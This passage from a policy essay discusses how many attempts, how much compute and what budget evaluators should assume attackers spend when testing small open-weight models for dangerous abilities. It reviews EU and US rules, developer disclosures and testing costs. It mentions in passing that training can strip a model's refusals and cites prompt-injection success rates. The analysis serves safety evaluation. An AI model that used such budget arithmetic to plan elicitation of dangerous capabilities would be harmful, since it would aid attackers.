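If the model never succeeds, there is no curve to extend. Irregular treats this as a likely sign that the task is beyond the model, but asks evaluators to report how much they spent before giving up. By the zero-success bound, the cost per success is probably at least a third of that amount. After $10,000 without a success, it is probably above $3,300, but after $2 it could be as little as 67 cents. To show that an attacker with $1,000 has less than a 5% chance of success, an evaluator would have to spend about $58,000 on the task without succeeding once.

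### New tools and further training

Singh and Singh point out that a success rate describes the whole test set-up, including the limits and the software that reads the model's answers. If attackers change the set-up, even a precise estimate may no longer apply. For example, more attempts with Wei and colleagues' original workflow would not have shown how much a redesigned one helped. Irregular recommends adding a margin to cost estimates to allow for attackers with better agents or techniques, but doesn't say how large it should be.

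Further training can have an even larger effect. If it raises the success rate on a task from 0.01% to 1%, an attacker needs only about a hundredth as many attempts. It can also change how pass@k improves with more attempts, as it does in the simplified mathematical model that *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) analyses. A forecast from the released weights may therefore be wrong for a version that someone trains later.

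An evaluator can reduce this error by first training the model for the dangerous task, then forecasting from the trained version. Jones and colleagues warn that searching for a behaviour this way can miss it if the search fails or covers the wrong methods. Attackers will also have years to find better training data and tools, and an evaluator cannot measure how much those will add before release, however many attempts they run.

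## What laws, codes and release reports say about test budgets

Regulators could decide how much compute an evaluator should assume an attacker will spend. The main European and American texts describe the attacker but give no figure for an inference budget, and the most detailed text doesn't apply to most small models.

### The training threshold

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties, including safety testing, on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb estimates that number from the model's size and the amount of text it learned from:

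training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The table applies the rule to three imaginary small models and to Beam, an open-weight model released by Reflection AI. Beam has 501.3 billion parameters, far too many for one graphics card, but it uses only 23.4 billion of them for each token, and the rule counts only those. The figures for Beam come from Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

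| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Training operations | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 9 billion | 20 trillion | 1.1 × 10^24 | 11% |
| Small model | 32 billion | 20 trillion | 3.8 × 10^24 | 38% |
| Small model | 40 billion | 20 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 | 48% |
| Beam, first training stage only | 23.4 billion | 23.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 33% |

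A 40-billion-parameter model would cross the threshold only after training on about 42 trillion tokens. Beam may have crossed it later, because Reflection AI went on to train it for four weeks on 10,500 graphics chips. If regulators counted all of that work, each chip would have needed to average about 2.6 × 10^14 operations a second for Beam to cross the threshold, a rate such chips can easily reach.

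The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. But the act ties systemic risk to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so a small model would rarely qualify however heavily people used it. The drafters of the EU's safety code wrote, in a statement in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website's *AI Act Documents*, that they expected the systemic-risk duties to cover only about 5 to 15 companies. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* also exempted openly licensed models below the systemic-risk tier from its transparency rules, leaving their developers subject only to the copyright rules. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, sets a threshold ten times higher than the EU's, at 10^26 operations.

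Counting an attacker's operations towards the threshold would still leave nearly every small model exempt. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so an attacker who made 1,000 attempts of 50 million tokens each with a 32-billion-parameter model would use about 3.2 × 10^21 operations, or 0.03% of the threshold. Reaching it would take about three million attempts. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends including inference in any measure of performance, which is good advice if it means reporting a score for each budget rather than adding the attacker's operations to the developer's.

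The scope of these laws reflects the view that small models add little risk, whatever an attacker's inference budget. The framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI similarly covers only open models near the frontier.

### The European clause on attackers

Developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models with systemic risk can use the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) to show that they comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as voluntary but thinks it may shape what other countries expect of frontier developers.

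The code's elicitation clause requires developers to at least "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario". Its examples include adapting test-time compute, another name for the inference budget. This is the matched-attacker view, but the words "at least" make the attacker's budget a minimum. The clause also requires developers to minimise the risk of underestimating the model, which brings it closer to AISI's position. That requirement would be harder to meet if a developer stopped at the attacker's expected budget while the score was still rising.

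The code suggests that 20 business days is long enough for most evaluations, but calls only for "adequate" computing, including enough for long runs, parallel runs and repeats. Its glossary describes one attacker with a budget, a group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation. This group closely resembles RAND's third class. However, the definition concerns people who attack the developer's organisation, and the elicitation clause doesn't refer to it. If it did, evaluators could convert the budget into a number of attempts. At the rental prices used earlier, $1 million buys between 8,000 and 400,000 long runs of a small model.

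Developers can also skip some of the testing, including evaluation by outsiders, if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher on light benchmarks. The reference can be any model already on the market when the Commission published the code in July 2025, provided the developer knows enough about it and has no reason to think its risks unacceptable. Many of those models may never have been tested with a large budget. Two models with almost equal scores after one attempt can also have very different scores after 1,000. The code asks for a wide safety margin to cover measurement error, and a developer could base that margin on results at several budgets.

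### American guidance

The United States has guidance that reaches some small models, though it is also voluntary. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology's US AI Safety Institute (later CAISI), covers models with "at least tens of billions of parameters" that perform well at seriously dangerous tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It could therefore cover a 32-billion-parameter model but not a 9-billion-parameter one. The size limit comes from an executive order that the government has since revoked, and according to a footnote in the draft, people can also misuse many smaller, specialised models.

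The draft contains parts of all three views. Evaluators should maximise the model's performance on dangerous tasks. If an attacker could apply more effort or resources than the evaluators did, the evaluators should account for that gap when interpreting the results. Because the whole document concerns marginal risk, they should also consider which other tools the attacker already has.

For tests of safeguards, NIST suggests making up for testers' more limited resources by giving them extra access or an easier task. It also describes a "margin of safety", which can allow for attackers' additional time, resources and knowledge. It doesn't explain how to calculate the margin, but the arithmetic is simple for repeated attempts. If a model fails in all 12 test attempts and an attacker can make 320, the attacker could still be almost certain to succeed at least once, so the test would have to be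 treated as almost uninformative.

NIST's draft also suggests starting with cheap tests and moving to expensive ones only if the first are inconclusive or indicate a risk. This is a sensible way to save money, as long as evaluators don't take a few failed attempts as evidence that the model lacks the ability.

CAISI has also drafted guidance on automated benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2. Box Commons' public response, *Comment on NIST AI 800-2*, praises the draft for covering limits on an agent's tokens, time and cost, and rules for when to stop an open-ended task. Readers need these details to tell whether a failure reflects the model's ability or its budget.

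### "The Inference Gap"

Ord warns in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that heavier inference could derail regulation based on training thresholds. Goemans (2026) argues similarly, in a paper from Google DeepMind and GovAI, that rules for individual models become less effective as more progress comes from inference and from the software around a model.

Caparelli Piochi's *The Inference Gap*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, makes the more specific claim that a developer can train a model below the threshold, add inference, and match frontier models without facing the stricter rules. The paper identifies three problems and proposes a reform for each. The last column of the table covers what each reform could do about a small model that people run on their own machines.

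| Problem | Proposed reform | Effect on a small open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Models below the threshold can match frontier models | Developers declare the largest reasoning budget that users can set for each request | The developer can publish a figure but can't enforce it |
| Evaluators test at a fixed budget, and users later exceed it | Evaluators test dangerous capabilities at the largest budget available to users | Users set their own limits, so evaluators still have to choose a budget |
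| Auditors can't see a model's reasoning or can't rely on it | Developers keep records of the reasoning in high-risk uses | The developer never receives the text |

Caparelli Piochi accepts that the first reform works only where a company controls access, and proposes that developers of open-weight models publish the information with the model instead. The second reform is the most useful for small models, but applying it requires an assumption about the attacker.

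If the reforms were added to the EU code, as Caparelli Piochi suggests, they would still miss most models trained below the threshold, because the code's safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. The other suggested route, through the testing methods of government AI institutes, doesn't have this limit.

The main evidence for the claim is DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that took about 3.5 × 10^24 operations to train and matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. This is good evidence that a model trained with about a third of the threshold compute could compete with a leading one, but weaker evidence that inference was the reason. Both models reasoned at length before answering, and DeepSeek had trained R1 specifically to do so. OpenAI hasn't published o1's training compute, so outsiders can't tell how much training R1 avoided. Running R1 at several inference budgets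 would better test the effect of inference. R1 also has 671 billion parameters, so its success doesn't show what a small model can do.

Caparelli Piochi also reports that smaller models with extended reasoning can beat models 14 times larger. This matches a result by Snell and colleagues, whose work the poster cites. Their result comes from mathematics problems that the smaller model could already solve some of the time, and it may not extend to tasks where the smaller model nearly always fails.

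Other evidence makes part of the claim plausible. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reasoning models did as well on certain mathematics and science tests as ordinary models with ten times the training compute. A gain of that size would put the 9-billion-parameter model in the table above roughly level with an ordinary model at the threshold. But in one comparison on GPQA's science questions, a model with a tenth of the training compute needed about 1.6 million tokens to reach a score that the larger model reached with 111,000.

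Matching a model at the threshold is also easier than matching the frontier, which is now well past that threshold. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, both much larger than any small model, fell behind the best closed models on long cyberattacks even with 100 million tokens. The claim is therefore believable for short problems with written answers, but nobody has shown that it holds for small models on long, dangerous tasks.

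One supporting argument from Caparelli Piochi is that the total inference used by agents can far exceed a model's training compute. That could be true across all the users of a popular model, but it is wrong for an individual attacker. An attacker who made 1,000 long attempts with a 32-billion-parameter model would use less than 0.1% of the operations that went into training it.

### What developers disclose

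Developers can publish their test budgets even where no law requires it. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared eight developers' disclosures with the EU code's elicitation clause. The table combines its findings with what OpenAI's researchers reported about their worst-case tests of gpt-oss. "Not stated" means the institute found no mention of elicitation, though the developer may have done some without publishing it.

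| Developer and model | Weights | Attempts, tokens or time | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b | Open | 12 attempts per hacking puzzle | Command line and web browser |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Closed | 12 attempts in cyber tests | Tools in cyber tests |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Closed | Flexible token limits in cyber tests, five attempts in a virology test | Code editor and command line |
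| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 10 to 50 attempts in cyber tests, 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours in AI research tests | Tools in cyber tests |
| Meta, Llama 4 | Open | Not stated | Not stated |
| DeepSeek, R1 | Open | Not stated | Not stated |
| Z.AI, GLM-4.6 | Open | Not stated | Not stated |
| xAI, Grok-4 | Closed | Not stated | Not stated |
| Alibaba, Qwen3-Max | Closed | Not stated | Not stated |

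Google DeepMind's two sets of AI research runs each add up to about 32 hours, so readers can see how dividing the same time differently affects the result. No other entry gives a total this way. OpenAI's 12 attempts are easy to compare with an attacker's, but estimating their cost also requires the number of tokens per attempt.

The three open models in the Future of Life Institute's comparison all lack this information. The reason seems to be each company's habits and probably not openness, since two closed models lack it too and OpenAI published its attempt count for the open-weight gpt-oss. These models are from 2025, and newer releases may be better documented.

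None of the models in the table is small. OpenAI based its decision to release gpt-oss-20b partly on tests of the larger gpt-oss model. Relying on those tests is reasonable if attackers would run both models equally often, because the larger one should usually do better. It is less safe if attackers could run the smaller one many more times for the same money, or privately on a computer they already own.

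Reflection AI's report on Beam covers tests for biological, chemical and cyber misuse, and an outside cyber evaluation by Irregular. In its summary, the company highlights that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones, but attackers can remove the refusals with further training.

The company's claim that Beam needs a quarter to a third of the inference compute of many models in its class may matter more. If the claim is true, money that bought 100 attempts with one of those models would buy 300 to 400 with Beam. On a task with a 1% success rate per attempt, the chance of at least one success would rise from 63% to between 95% and 98%. An assessor who copied the number of attempts from an older model's evaluation would test Beam too little.

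Reporting results by number of attempts is already normal for prompt injection, in which an attacker writes inputs designed to get around a model's safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report*'s November 2025 update collects developers' own figures, which show that attackers who had ten attempts succeeded about half the time. If the attempts were independent, the success rate per attempt would be only about 7%, so a single-attempt figure would have looked far more reassuring. Developers could report tests of dangerous capabilities in the same way.

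Staged release could provide better information about budgets. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* recommends studying ways to offer partial access before publishing the weights, and NIST's draft suggests first offering a model through the developer's own service. The developer could then see how many attempts people make, how long they run agents and what they achieve. These records would probably understate the most serious misuse, because a careful attacker would wait for the weights and work in private.

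### Who could pay for large tests

Small developers can reasonably object that they can't afford tests like AISI's. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes a public leaderboard that cost $40,000 for 21,730 runs, covering nine AI models and nine benchmarks. The average was $1.84 per run, although costs differ enormously between benchmarks. Detecting a 1% success rate on each of AISI's 71 capture-the-flag tasks takes 21,300 runs, which would cost about $39,000 for one small model at that average price.

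How serious this is depends on the developer. Training a 9-billion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens would take about 750,000 hours on H100 cards, assuming each card performs 400 trillion operations a second, and cost about $3.4 million at $4.50 an hour. Testing would add just over 1% to that cost. But someone who spent $500 adapting another company's model would face a test bill 78 times what they spent on the adaptation.

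Short attempts are much cheaper. They cost about three cents each for the 32-billion-parameter model that Wei and colleagues tested, so 21,300 attempts would cost about $640, which even a small company could pay.

Expertise may be harder to obtain than computing power. The EU code suggests that evaluators should have a doctorate or equivalent experience, a record of designing evaluations, or three years' work in a relevant field. NIST's draft warns that experts may closely guard information about chemical and biological weapons. A five-person company can rent a graphics card in minutes but can't easily find a virologist who is allowed to see sensitive test questions.

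Government institutes could pay for the large tests and supply the experts. AISI and CAISI already test large open-weight models, and they could apply the same methods to small ones at a much lower cost per run. Testing 20 small models a year at $39,000 each would cost an institute about $780,000 in computing. Outside testing would also prevent developers from choosing a weak attacker to make their own model look safe.

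Staff and time could still be short, since the people who test frontier models are already struggling to keep up. An institute could begin with many short attempts on every model, then reserve long runs for those that show some ability. It could also concentrate on the models that other developers build on. Someone who made minor changes to a tested model could rely on the published results, but further training on hacking or virology would require a new test.

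An institute can download a published model without asking anyone, but by then a worrying result can't stop the release. For testing to affect that decision, developers would have to share the weights in advance and wait for the results. The EU code lets small and mid-sized companies ask the Commission's AI Office for help with outside evaluations, but this provision also covers only models with systemic risk, so most developers of small models would need a separate programme.
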